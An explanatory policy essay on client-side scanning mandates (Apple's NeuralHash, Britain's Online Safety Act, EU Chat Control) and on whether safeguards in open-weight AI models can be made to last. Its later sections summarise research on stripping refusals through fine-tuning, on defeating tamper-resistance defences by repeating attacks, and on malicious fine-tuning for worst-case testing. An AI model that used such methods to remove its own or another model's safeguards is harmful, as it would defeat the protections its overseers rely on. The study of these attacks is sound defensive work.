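When a government orders a company to weaken a product, the company may stop offering it instead. Apple withdrew a feature from one country and kept selling phones there. Anthropic could not limit its withdrawal in this way in June 2026, when it turned off two hosted models for everyone to comply with the Commerce Department's order on foreign access.

AI developers have also withheld open-weight models from Europeans. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its coming multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. When it published Llama 3.2 that September, the licence denied rights to the multimodal versions to people living in the EU and companies based there. They could still use the text-only versions, and products that others had built with the multimodal ones. Meta's main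 dispute with European regulators at the time was over training on people's posts, so this is evidence that developers will withhold open models over regulation in general, but not that a safeguard mandate would make them do so.

Apple can enforce its withdrawal because it runs iCloud and knows which country an account belongs to. To keep Llama 3.2 out of the EU, Meta had only its licence and whatever checks a download site applied. Anyone outside the EU could download the model and send it to a friend in Berlin, who could run it in breach of the licence. Withholding an open model from one country therefore reduces the developer's legal risk there and probably discourages large companies from using it, but does little to stop someone who wants it for a crime.

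Britain could narrow its order to British users because Apple can give different accounts different protection. A safeguard mandate is harder to confine to one country. If a developer filters its training data to satisfy one government and publishes a single set of weights, the filtering affects users everywhere, including security researchers whose governments may want them to have the unfiltered model. The developer could publish an unfiltered version for other countries, but people in the first country could download it too.

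## Scanning private messages: Apple, Britain and the European Union

Unlike the FBI's effort to open one dead man's phone, a scanning mandate applies to everyone who uses a service, because it is meant to find people the police don't yet suspect. Most proposals concern images of child sexual abuse. If a service is end-to-end encrypted, the company cannot look for these images on its servers, so it would have to look on users' devices, which is called client-side scanning. In August 2021 Apple announced a detailed design for this, although no law required it to.

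### Apple's design

Apple planned to check photos on American customers' iPhones as the phones uploaded them to iCloud. Each phone would compare the photos with a list of known child abuse images from child-protection organisations, chiefly the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of such images in the United States. Apple used a perceptual hash, a short code computed from what an image looks like, so that a resized or compressed copy should get the same code as the original. An exact comparison of files would miss a copy with even one changed pixel. Apple's version, NeuralHash, used a neural network to reduce each image to 96 bits.

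Apple encrypted the list so that the phone's owner could not read it and the phone could not detect whether a photo had matched. Each upload would carry an encrypted record of the result and a small copy of the photo. Each matching photo would also supply one piece of a key, and Apple's servers would need about 30 pieces to rebuild the key and open the records. Until then, Apple would learn nothing about the matches. Once the records were open, an employee would look at the matching photos and, if they showed abuse, close the account and report it to NCMEC.

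Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. In its tests, three of 100 million ordinary photos matched the list by mistake. If the real rate were about thirty times higher, at one in a million, and errors were independent, someone would still need nearly six million photos to have a one in a trillion chance of 30 false matches. Apple's figure was therefore believable for accidental matches, although people often take many similar photos, which could all match by mistake together. The figure did not cover deliberate attempts to fool the system.

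### Colliding images

NeuralHash was already on people's iPhones. On 18 August, 13 days after the announcement, a developer published instructions for extracting it. Within hours a researcher had made a patch of grey noise with the same hash as a photo of a dog, and others soon made more natural-looking images with matching hashes. Apple replied that the extracted version was not final, and that its servers would check every match with a second, secret hash before an employee saw it.

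This was a fairly good answer to the fear that someone could frame an innocent person. The attacker would have to get about 30 specially made images into the victim's library, fool a hash they could not examine, and then fool a human reviewer. Apple had a weaker answer to evasion. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues showed in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2022) that slight changes could give an image a different NeuralHash while leaving it looking much the same to a person. Someone with a copy of the program could test such changes in private, as Blaze had tested guesses on his own Clipper card. An abuser could also turn off iCloud Photos, since Apple planned to check only uploads.

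In October 2021 fourteen security experts, including Blaze and several others who had co-written *Keys Under Doormats*, published *Bugs in Our Pockets*. They argued that client-side scanning leaves the encryption intact but defeats its purpose. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community, summarises their view as being that such scanning is bulk interception spread across every device.

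They also worried that governments would add other material to the list. A perceptual hash works as well on a protest poster as on an abuse image, and customers could not check which the list contained. Apple promised to refuse such demands and to use only hashes that organisations in at least two countries had supplied. That would have made it hard for one government to add material secretly, but it would have protected users much less against a law ordering Apple to use a different list, or against a secret order like the later British iCloud notice.

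Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, on the day it announced Advanced Data Protection. By the following year, Apple had largely adopted its critics' case. Its director of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, told a child-safety group that year that scanning would create new vulnerabilities for data thieves to exploit, and that searching for one kind of content would open the door to bulk surveillance.

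### The case for scanning

In 2023 NCMEC received 36.2 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. More than 30 million came from Meta's services, and Apple sent 267. Differences in abusers' behavior can't explain a gap that large, which mostly reflects which company was looking for the material. In 2024 the total fell to 20.5 million, partly because Meta changed how it grouped duplicate reports. NCMEC also blamed Meta's expanded use of end-to-end encryption.

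These figures count reports rather than crimes or children. Meta examined the material it had reported in two months of 2020 and found that more than 90% was identical or very similar to content it had reported before. Copies of six videos made up over half of the material. These copies continue to harm the children in the videos, and matching can reduce that harm. But most of the reports could not have led the police to a child they did not already know about.

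British ministers have emphasised newer kinds of abuse. In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, Nandy (2026), the minister responsible for online safety, told Parliament that around 9,000 child sexual abuse offences a year involve an online element, and that almost a quarter of online blackmail involves victims under 18. She also cited the Internet Watch Foundation's belief that children themselves take 91% of the images, often after being groomed or coerced. Matching against a list of known images cannot detect newly taken pictures.

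Supporters therefore want companies to look for three things. Known images are the easiest to detect, since the software only has to recognise a copy. To find images nobody has catalogued, a classifier has to judge whether a picture shows abuse, which can depend on the age of the person shown. Detecting grooming means judging from a conversation whether an adult is approaching a child in order to abuse them. These last two kinds of detection are the most prone to error, but also the most valuable, because they could lead police to a child who is in danger now.

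### How many innocent messages

Nearly all messages are innocent, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a service carries 10 billion messages a day (WhatsApp alone was carrying about ten times as many by 2020). Suppose also that 10,000 of them contain abuse material or grooming, and that the software catches 90% of those, or 9,000. With a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, it would also flag

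10 billion × 0.001 = 10 million innocent messages a day

| False-positive rate | Innocent messages flagged per day | Share of flagged messages that are really abusive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 million | 0.009% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 0.09% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10,000 | 47% |
| 3 in 100 million | 300 | 97% |

The last row uses the rate Apple measured for NeuralHash and shows why matching known images is much easier to defend than the alternatives. In the second row, if each flagged message took a minute to check, the service would need about 21,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. They would spend nearly all their time reading private messages from people who had done nothing wrong.

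The number of abusive messages here is invented. A higher number would improve the figures in the last column but barely change the number of false alarms. A company can reduce false alarms by waiting for several matches on one account, as Apple intended to, but it would then miss someone who sends a single new picture of a child.

*Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), a Swedish campaigner's account, says that companies scanning under the EU's temporary rules will have to publish their hits and false positives from 1 February 2027. These figures may be better than the data available now.

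### Britain's unused power

Section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, issue technology notices. According to Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology, Annex 10* (2026), a notice can require a company to use accredited software to find terrorist content shared publicly, or child sexual abuse content shared publicly or privately. For abuse content, Ofcom can instead order the company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or obtain suitable technology.

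While the bill was in Parliament, WhatsApp and Signal said they would rather lose their British users than weaken their encryption. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told the BBC that no technology could scan messages without breaking encryption, according to Verdict, a business technology site. In September 2023 a minister, Stephen Parkinson, assured the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue a notice only where it was technically feasible and an accredited tool existed. Campaigners welcomed this as a retreat, but the government insisted that its position had not changed and left the power in the bill, which became law in October.

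Before Ofcom can order a company to use a particular tool, someone has to accredit the tool against government-approved accuracy standards. Ofcom consulted on the standards in December 2024 and advised the government in May 2026. The government published the final version, *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), on 4 September, almost three years after the act passed.

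Ofcom's May draft does not set a maximum false-positive rate. Developers answer questions about a tool under four principles, which are performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. An answer earns five points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, one if it has notable limitations, and none if it is missing or misleading. The tool needs 80% of the available points on performance metrics, 40% on each other objective, and 60% on each principle. If there were five questions about performance metrics, a developer could earn full points on four, leave the fifth blank and still reach 80%.

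The assessors can mark down a tool with poor results, so the missing number doesn't mean that any tool would pass. But they would mostly be judging the developer's own evidence. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom rejected mandatory independent testing. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology, Annex 7* (2026) accepts that such tools will mostly process harmless content, but does not require developers to test them on a fixed mixture of harmful and harmless material. It also postpones assessing the dangers of using a tool in an end-to-end encrypted service until Ofcom decides whether to issue a notice, so a tool could be accredited before anyone had shown that it could work safely inside WhatsApp.

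By mid-November 2026 Ofcom had not announced that any tool was accredited, according to Martin's *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (2026). It therefore still could not order a company to install one. The "best endeavours" option seems to offer a way around this, since it applies to technology that a company has yet to develop or find. Such an order would be hard to reconcile with Parkinson's assurance. The free-speech group Index on Censorship goes further in *Breaking encryption is legally & practically unworkable* (2025), arguing that notices would in effect end encrypted messaging in Britain and breach human rights law.

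Ofcom has meanwhile used its ordinary powers, which are narrower. On 16 November it completed new rules that require large platforms to look for abuse images, including uncatalogued ones, but only in content that users share publicly. It told campaigners who wanted client-side scanning that it had no power under the act to regulate devices. On encrypted services, platforms can judge a group by details such as its profile picture and description, without reading the messages. Martin also reports that companies need not follow a rule that would "materially compromise the security" of their service, though high costs alone do not exempt them.

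Murray laid the rules before Parliament the same day (*Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, 2026). Either House has 40 days to object, and the rules would probably take effect in February 2027.

The government also wants to regulate devices, which Ofcom has no power over. In September, Nandy promised a law requiring major technology companies to build protections into phones and tablets to stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images. Apple and Google had offered changes after three months of talks, but she thought the changes fell short. She said the government would reconsider the law if companies solved the problem first.

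Such a blocker would examine pictures on the device, as Apple's scanner would have done, but it need not report anyone. Mistaking a holiday photo for a nude one would inconvenience a teenager, but nobody else would see the picture. This avoids much of the harm to privacy, as long as a later government doesn't add reporting. The government is again committed to a legal duty while companies are still working out how to meet it.

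### The European Union's long negotiation

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation under which an authority could order a service to search for known and new images of child sexual abuse, and for grooming. The proposal covered encrypted services but did not explain how they should comply. The detection technology had to be effective, reliable, no more intrusive than necessary and in line with the "state of the art in the industry". Opponents called the plan Chat Control.

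The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both had to approve the proposal, and both found it too broad. In November 2023 Parliament voted to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages and to allow scanning orders only as a last resort, for a limited time and with a judge's approval. Governments in the Council could not agree. Belgium, which was chairing the talks, called off a vote in June 2024 because the proposal lacked the necessary majority, and Hungary also failed to secure one later that year. Denmark tried again in October 2025, but gave up on compulsory scanning after Germany refused to support it.

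On 26 November 2025 the Council agreed on a position without an explicit duty to scan. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, quotes critics who thought it would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily" by treating those that refused less favourably. But a company could lawfully decline, which the Commission's original text would not have allowed.

EU privacy law generally forbids services from examining private messages, so since 2021 services that scanned voluntarily had relied on a temporary exemption, which was due to expire on 3 April 2026. According to a campaigner whom Tsai quotes, Parliament rejected automated checks for unknown material by a single vote in March. The EU did not adopt a new exemption until July, apparently leaving a gap of about three months. The new exemption lasts until 3 April 2028 and does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages.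 Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app for young people, scan messages under the exemption.

In the 2026 talks about permanent rules, the Council wants to let services scan everyone if they choose, while Parliament wants to require scanning, but only of suspects, as Meister (2026) explains in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*. Parliament's version is compulsory but far less intrusive for most people. It would also limit the searches to known images, which should reduce false alarms.

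The governments still disagree about how far voluntary scanning should go. According to a German diplomatic cable from 18 November, described in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, at least nine countries favoured covering known images, new images and grooming. Others wanted to leave out grooming, and some wanted to cover only known images. France described giving up the scanning of encrypted messages as a concession to Parliament.

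*EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reported that a sixth round of talks at the end of September failed to settle the scanning of private chats. The Council's negotiators then acknowledged that they had no mandate to accept scanning orders limited to suspects, according to a note that Alexandersson summarised. By late November, the Council was apparently considering bypassing Parliament's negotiators (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*), though Ireland, which now chairs the Council, denied having approached the leaders of Parliament's political groups.

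For most of 2026, the only point that seemed settled was that the EU's scanning rules would not cover encrypted messages. A leaked document published on 1 December put that in doubt. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported the next day that Ireland had proposed removing the express protection for end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could open the way to client-side scanning. The change would not make such scanning compulsory, so Signal could presumably continue as before. Nearly 600 scientists had by then signed an open letter against the scanning plans, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026).

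As of early December 2026, the negotiators have not reached an agreement. They hope to finish on 8 December, but Reuter considers that far from certain. If they fail, the temporary exemption continues until 2028.

### Laws that wait for a method

British legislators created a scanning power before any tool had qualified for it, and the Commission proposed a scanning duty without a method that encrypted services could accept. Britain then postponed using its power, and the Council dropped the compulsory part of the proposal. The delay spared companies from having to install scanners that might have flagged millions of innocent messages. It also left child-safety campaigners with a law that had not yet done what they wanted in encrypted chats.

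The phrase "technically feasible" described the problem poorly. Apple had designed a scanner for known images that could probably have run on a billion phones, but nobody had a scanner that could examine people's messages and leave them as private as before. How much privacy to give up is a political choice, and ministers can put it off by promising to wait until scanning is feasible.

AI laws can have the same problem when they require "state of the art" safeguards, a phrase that also appears in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Section 121 sets a threshold that a tool must meet before Ofcom can order a company to use it, whereas a state-of-the-art duty requires only the best available method, even if that method is weak. A developer could therefore comply fully and still publish a model whose safeguards a competent stranger can remove in a day.

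Legislators could, for example, avoid this by specifying how much fine-tuning a safeguard must withstand from an attacker with a given budget, and how much of the model's ability the attacker may have left afterwards. They would also need someone other than the developer to run the test, a requirement Ofcom decided not to impose for scanners. A regulator would have to be able to revise the limits as attacks improved.

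Legislators would also have to decide what happens when no method passes. Messaging companies can keep operating without a scanner and add one in a software update if a good one appears. The developer of an open-weight model cannot change the copies people have already downloaded. If the law allows release anyway, those copies will have weak safeguards permanently. If it forbids release until a method passes, it may amount to a ban on publishing capable models, and legislators should debate it as a ban.

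## Can safeguards in released weights be made to last?

Most developers protect their open-weight models with refusal training, which a few steps of fine-tuning can undo (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*). In each step, the training software runs the model on a batch of examples and adjusts its weights slightly. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that last for thousands of steps. So far, keeping dangerous knowledge out of the published weights has worked much better than trying to hide it there.

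### Why refusal training is shallow

Refusal training uses far less data than pretraining and leaves most of the model's knowledge intact. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote earlier researchers who described fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities. Someone who wants to remove the refusals therefore only has to change how the model responds to requests, without teaching it any biology.

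Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. The model could still do well on graduate-level science questions (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). People have also published "uncensored" versions of many other open models, so a user doesn't need to know how to do the training.

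Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that models became more willing to answer harmful requests after being fine-tuned on harmless data. A company that trains a model on its customer service records could weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make dangerous knowledge hard to recover. They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, to process text about a dangerous subject as if it were noise. Such methods, known as unlearning, make a model appear to lack the knowledge, but fine-tuning usually brings it back. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), therefore adds a second phase that trains the model against simulated fine-tuning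 attacks.

In each round, the software fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measures how much of the knowledge has returned. It then adjusts the original so that the same attack would recover less. TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[T(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · R(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the copy after the attack, and E is the average over the attacks that the developer simulates. T is low when the attacked copy's predictions of what comes next in a dangerous text remain uncertain. R measures damage to ordinary ability by combining the defended model's prediction errors on harmless text with the change in its internal activity since the start of the second phase. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much T and R count, and for biology Tamirisa and colleagues used 4 and 1. Calculating exactly how each weight affects the result of a 64-step attack would take a great deal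 of computation, so they treated the attack as a fixed addition to the weights.

The choice of reward made a large difference. An earlier approach rewarded the defended model for increasing the attacker's prediction errors. The model learned to produce huge errors in the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered. Rewarding uncertainty instead seemed to hold the simulated attacker back for all 64 steps.

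To measure dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues used WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions. The questions are not hazardous themselves, but they cover expert knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. They attacked the defended models in up to 26 ways, mostly for 500 steps:

| Subject | Original model | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks, on average | General knowledge before and after TAR |
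|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

With every earlier method tested, the model's biology score climbed back above 60%, so TAR looked like a breakthrough, although it lowered the model's general knowledge score by about ten points. TAR was less successful at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers still worked 64% of the time, compared with 73% for ordinary refusal training.

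But an average over attacks can mislead, because an attacker can try several times and keep the best result. Qi and colleagues used the original code to repeat three of the biology attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third recovered a score of about 45%. In the repeats, all three recovered more than 60% at least once, close to the undefended model's score. A small change to ordinary training settings then made the attack succeed consistently. The defence had worked partly by making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable, which is close to the weakness that Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to avoid.

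Qi and colleagues quote an early version of the TAR paper as claiming resistance to 5,000 steps. A later revision, which cites their critique, claims resistance to hundreds of steps. Qi and colleagues also broke RepNoise, another defence, by rerunning the RepNoise paper's own test with the training examples in a different order each time.

The model lost more of its ordinary ability than the general knowledge scores suggested. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 74% to 5%. It often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with gibberish. It also complied more often with other kinds of harmful request, probably because the new training had disrupted its old refusals.

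Hossain and colleagues ran a broader check with TamperBench, a testing system they built. They subjected 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, to nine kinds of tampering and tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied, and every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

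TAR lowered the worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76. But the TAR model scored only about 18% on the general test before any attack, compared with 45% for the original. Larger models were no harder to tamper with. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 examples. The tampering scores measure whether a model gives a convincing answer, and some of the answers might be useless to a real attacker. The scores are still strong evidence that refusals don't last, regardless of how much the model knows.

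These defences may be more useful against accidents. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. After they tuned a defence called Booster against it, one Chinese model's harm score fell from 0.56 to 0.07, but a Llama model's fell only to 0.41. A full-strength attack defeated Booster on every model they tried.

A review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps or more, while independent testers find that the best withstand several hundred.

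### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, from AISI, Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, tried to prevent models from learning dangerous biology in the first place. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Before training, they searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 documents on biological threats.

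In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues discarded every document containing two or more of the terms, which was 8.4% of the main training set. In another version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final phase of training and restored nearly half of them, using less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. Both versions tended to remove too much, but the researchers found no loss of ability outside biology.

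They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this, more than ten times as many as the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of those defences, called circuit breaking, but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biology.

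O'Brien and colleagues also tested more carefully than usual. On the original WMDP biology questions, someone who knows no biology can score 46% by always picking the longest answer. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and used a second test that didn't show the model all the options together. The same problem complicates the scores for TAR, because a rise from 28% to 35% might reflect better guessing as much as recovered knowledge.

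The attack was nevertheless small in absolute terms. It used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They think getting good data is the bigger obstacle. The WMDP team spent over $200,000 on its datasets and questions, and a collection of truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. But this protects the public only until someone publishes such a collection or a model trained on it.

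Filtering also can't stop a model from using information a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and put the scientific abstract containing the answer into each prompt. The filtered models did well on this open-book test. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from doing well, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and open-book prompts together. They point out that someone who can search for the information may not need the model to find it. That is true of a single fact, but a capable model could explain a dozen papers and help the user combine them. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models were too weak to show how useful that would be.

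Partial filtering appears to achieve much less. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for harmful content and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Important facts appear in many documents, so a model trained on half of those documents may still learn most of the facts.

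Filtering is probably less suitable for preventing hacking, which O'Brien and colleagues did not test. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Hacking requires some precise knowledge, such as how a particular flaw works, but finding a new flaw also takes general skill at reading code. Few developers would remove that skill from a model they hoped to sell to programmers.

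An attacker may also find it easier to restore a model's missing skill in hacking than in biology. Training a model in dangerous biology takes expert text, and checking its advice can take a laboratory. In hacking, a computer can check whether the model has broken into a practice system, so the model can learn by trial and error. OpenAI trained gpt-oss this way on hacking competition problems. The trained model still performed below OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged well short of its threshold for high cyber risk. Open models have improved a lot since then.

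### Putting risky knowledge in removable parts

Filtering forces a developer to choose between a model that knows virology and one that doesn't. A hospital or vaccine laboratory may need a model with that knowledge, while the public release should perhaps lack it, and training both from scratch is expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), from the software company AE Studio and Anthropic, presents a way to get both from one training run.

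A method called GRAM adds small modules to each layer of the model, one for each risky subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the software always updates the virology module, but updates the rest of the model only about half the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module. The developer can then delete the module before publishing the weights, and keep the full model on its own servers for approved users.

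Roland and colleagues tested this on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language. To measure what remained after deletion, they calculated how much training an ordinary model would need to predict text on the subject equally well. On this measure, GRAM came close to matching filtering, both in the knowledge it removed and in the knowledge it kept. Producing five versions with different knowledge took a fifth of the computing that five filtered models would have needed.

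GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training documents by subject, the filtered model could still predict text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training. With GRAM, the figure was 60%. Once a module has started to specialise in virology, it seems to absorb unlabelled virology papers too. This matters because nobody can label an internet-sized training set perfectly.

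They also trained models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters, and found that both filtering and GRAM removed knowledge more effectively as the models grew. That is encouraging, but gpt-oss-120b is more than twenty times as large as their largest model. Their fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They say a larger attack would probably recover some of the knowledge, as it would from a filtered model. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

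Developers can't use GRAM on a model they have already trained, but *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) introduces a method that moves knowledge within a finished model. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, known as experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

The REX method copies the experts that activate more on biology text than on ordinary text. It then trains only the copies on biology text and only the original experts on general text. The originals gradually lose their dangerous knowledge because nothing in their training maintains it. The developer then deletes the copies and uses a light form of unlearning to remove what remains of that knowledge.

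Jin and colleagues compared REX with nine unlearning methods. They fine-tuned each model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life science material taken out, and measured its score on the WMDP biology questions before and after. RMU was among the strongest of the older methods:

| Model | Original | REX, before → after | RMU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2% | 32.4% → 42.8% | 44.1% → 78.3% |
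| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% → 55.0% | 37.4% → 82.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.9% | 33.6% → 41.3% | 29.2% → 60.8% |

This comparison is not quite fair to RMU. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU models in the form that the public would receive. They fine-tuned the REX models with the removable experts still attached, then removed those experts, which had absorbed much of the dangerous knowledge that fine-tuning brought back. A developer could do the same before release, but someone who downloads the finished model has no such experts to absorb the knowledge, so these figures are weak evidence of how well REX would withstand an attacker.

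REX also reduces general ability more than its summary suggests. Removing the biology experts from the Qwen model lowered its general knowledge score by 2.9 points, but the whole procedure lowered it by 5.2. More than half of the loss was in biology and health subjects, which a medical user would notice. For cybersecurity, the general loss was smaller, at 1 to 2.5 points, and the WMDP score stayed near chance. But those questions test knowledge of hacking, so a model could fail them and still be good at finding flaws in code.

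### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can also test how dangerous its model would be without any safeguards, which avoids the question of whether they last. In July 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* reported little public evidence that the leading open-weight developers did this. OpenAI published its own attempt at such a test the following month, when it released gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's best internal methods. For biology, they removed the model's refusals, trained it to search the web, and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols containing errors that another model had inserted for it to find.

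On one biology test with long written answers, the published model scored zero because it refused to respond, while the maliciously trained version beat human experts. A regulator who tested only the published version would have learned almost nothing about what the model could do. However, even the maliciously trained version was worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

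OpenAI compared the malicious version of gpt-oss with o3, which it had judged to be below its threshold for high biological risk. The malicious version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. It was only slightly ahead of the best open models from other, mostly Chinese, developers. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned those models, so the real difference was probably smaller. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the danger, and OpenAI released it.

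This is much better evidence for a release decision than a refusal rate, but it has limits. Attackers will have better methods and data in a few years, while the published weights will stay the same. The comparison with rivals could also let risk rise a lot over time, if every developer may publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last one. OpenAI also ran the test itself and decided what the results meant.

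A developer that is unsure of the result can release the model in stages, and Özcan and colleagues recommend that developers plan for this. For a model that crosses a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, they suggest letting only verified researchers download it, or letting researchers work with it without receiving the weights. The developer could then look for problems while it can still withdraw access, though a single researcher could end the staged release early by leaking the weights. Staging gives everyone more time to prepare, but it doesn't make the published model harder to alter.

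### Locking weights to a chip

A developer could also encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can decrypt them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may make them less safe, and suggests hardware controls instead.

Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents the computer's owner can't read. The chip can send the developer a signed statement of what software is running there, a process called attestation. If the software is approved, the developer sends the key to the encrypted weights. The chip decrypts them inside the protected area, where the user can run the model but can't copy it or train away its refusals.

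*The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes that current hardware can protect weights, although most chips can't yet enforce a full set of rules on their use. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) names Nvidia's H100 as the first graphics chip with this kind of protection. It also describes two stricter designs. One identifies each chip by tiny manufacturing differences, so that a given copy of the weights works properly only on one chip. The other, from the company Taalas, builds a single model permanently into the silicon and runs it about ten times as fast as an ordinary graphics chip.

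Much of this work aims to protect the developer's business rather than the public. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), for example, proposes tying a customer's licensed weights to one device, which it describes as a new idea. The same lock could also keep a safeguard in place. It could give developers back some of the control they lose by publishing weights, since they could refuse to issue keys for a version with a serious fault.

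The NSA had a similar idea when it put Clipper's cipher in a tamper-resistant chip, but Blaze got around the escrow without opening the chip. A user might likewise get past a locked model's refusals with a cleverly worded prompt, as people do with hosted models. And anyone who extracted the weights from one chip could publish them as an ordinary file.

A locked model would also no longer be open-weight in the usual sense, because users couldn't change it or study its internals freely. A hospital could still run it without sending patient records elsewhere. But customers might not choose it over unlocked models that run on any suitable computer, just as few people chose the Clipper chip.

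### A cost that a regulator could test

No published method makes a safeguard permanent, but a regulator could still require a developer to show how much effort it takes to remove one. Qi and colleagues compare this to the way safes are rated. A TL-15 rating means that an expert with common burglary tools failed to open the safe in 15 minutes, though someone with more time or better tools might succeed.

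To earn such a rating, a model might have to withstand an outside team with 300 million tokens of relevant text and 50 hours on a specified chip. The team would try to raise the model's biology score above a set level while keeping 90% of its general ability. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models suggest that a small model could pass a test of roughly this size today. Nobody has shown that a large model could, or that a model of any size could pass a similar test for hacking ability.

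The team running the test should repeat each attack and report the attack's best result, because TAR looked strong on average but failed when attacks were repeated. It should test the exact file that the public will receive, which would close the gap in the REX comparison. It should check that the safeguarded model can still do arithmetic and answer simple biology questions, because a developer could pass any test of dangerous knowledge by publishing a model that can't answer any questions. A separate test with harmless data would show whether ordinary customers are likely to break the safeguard by accident.

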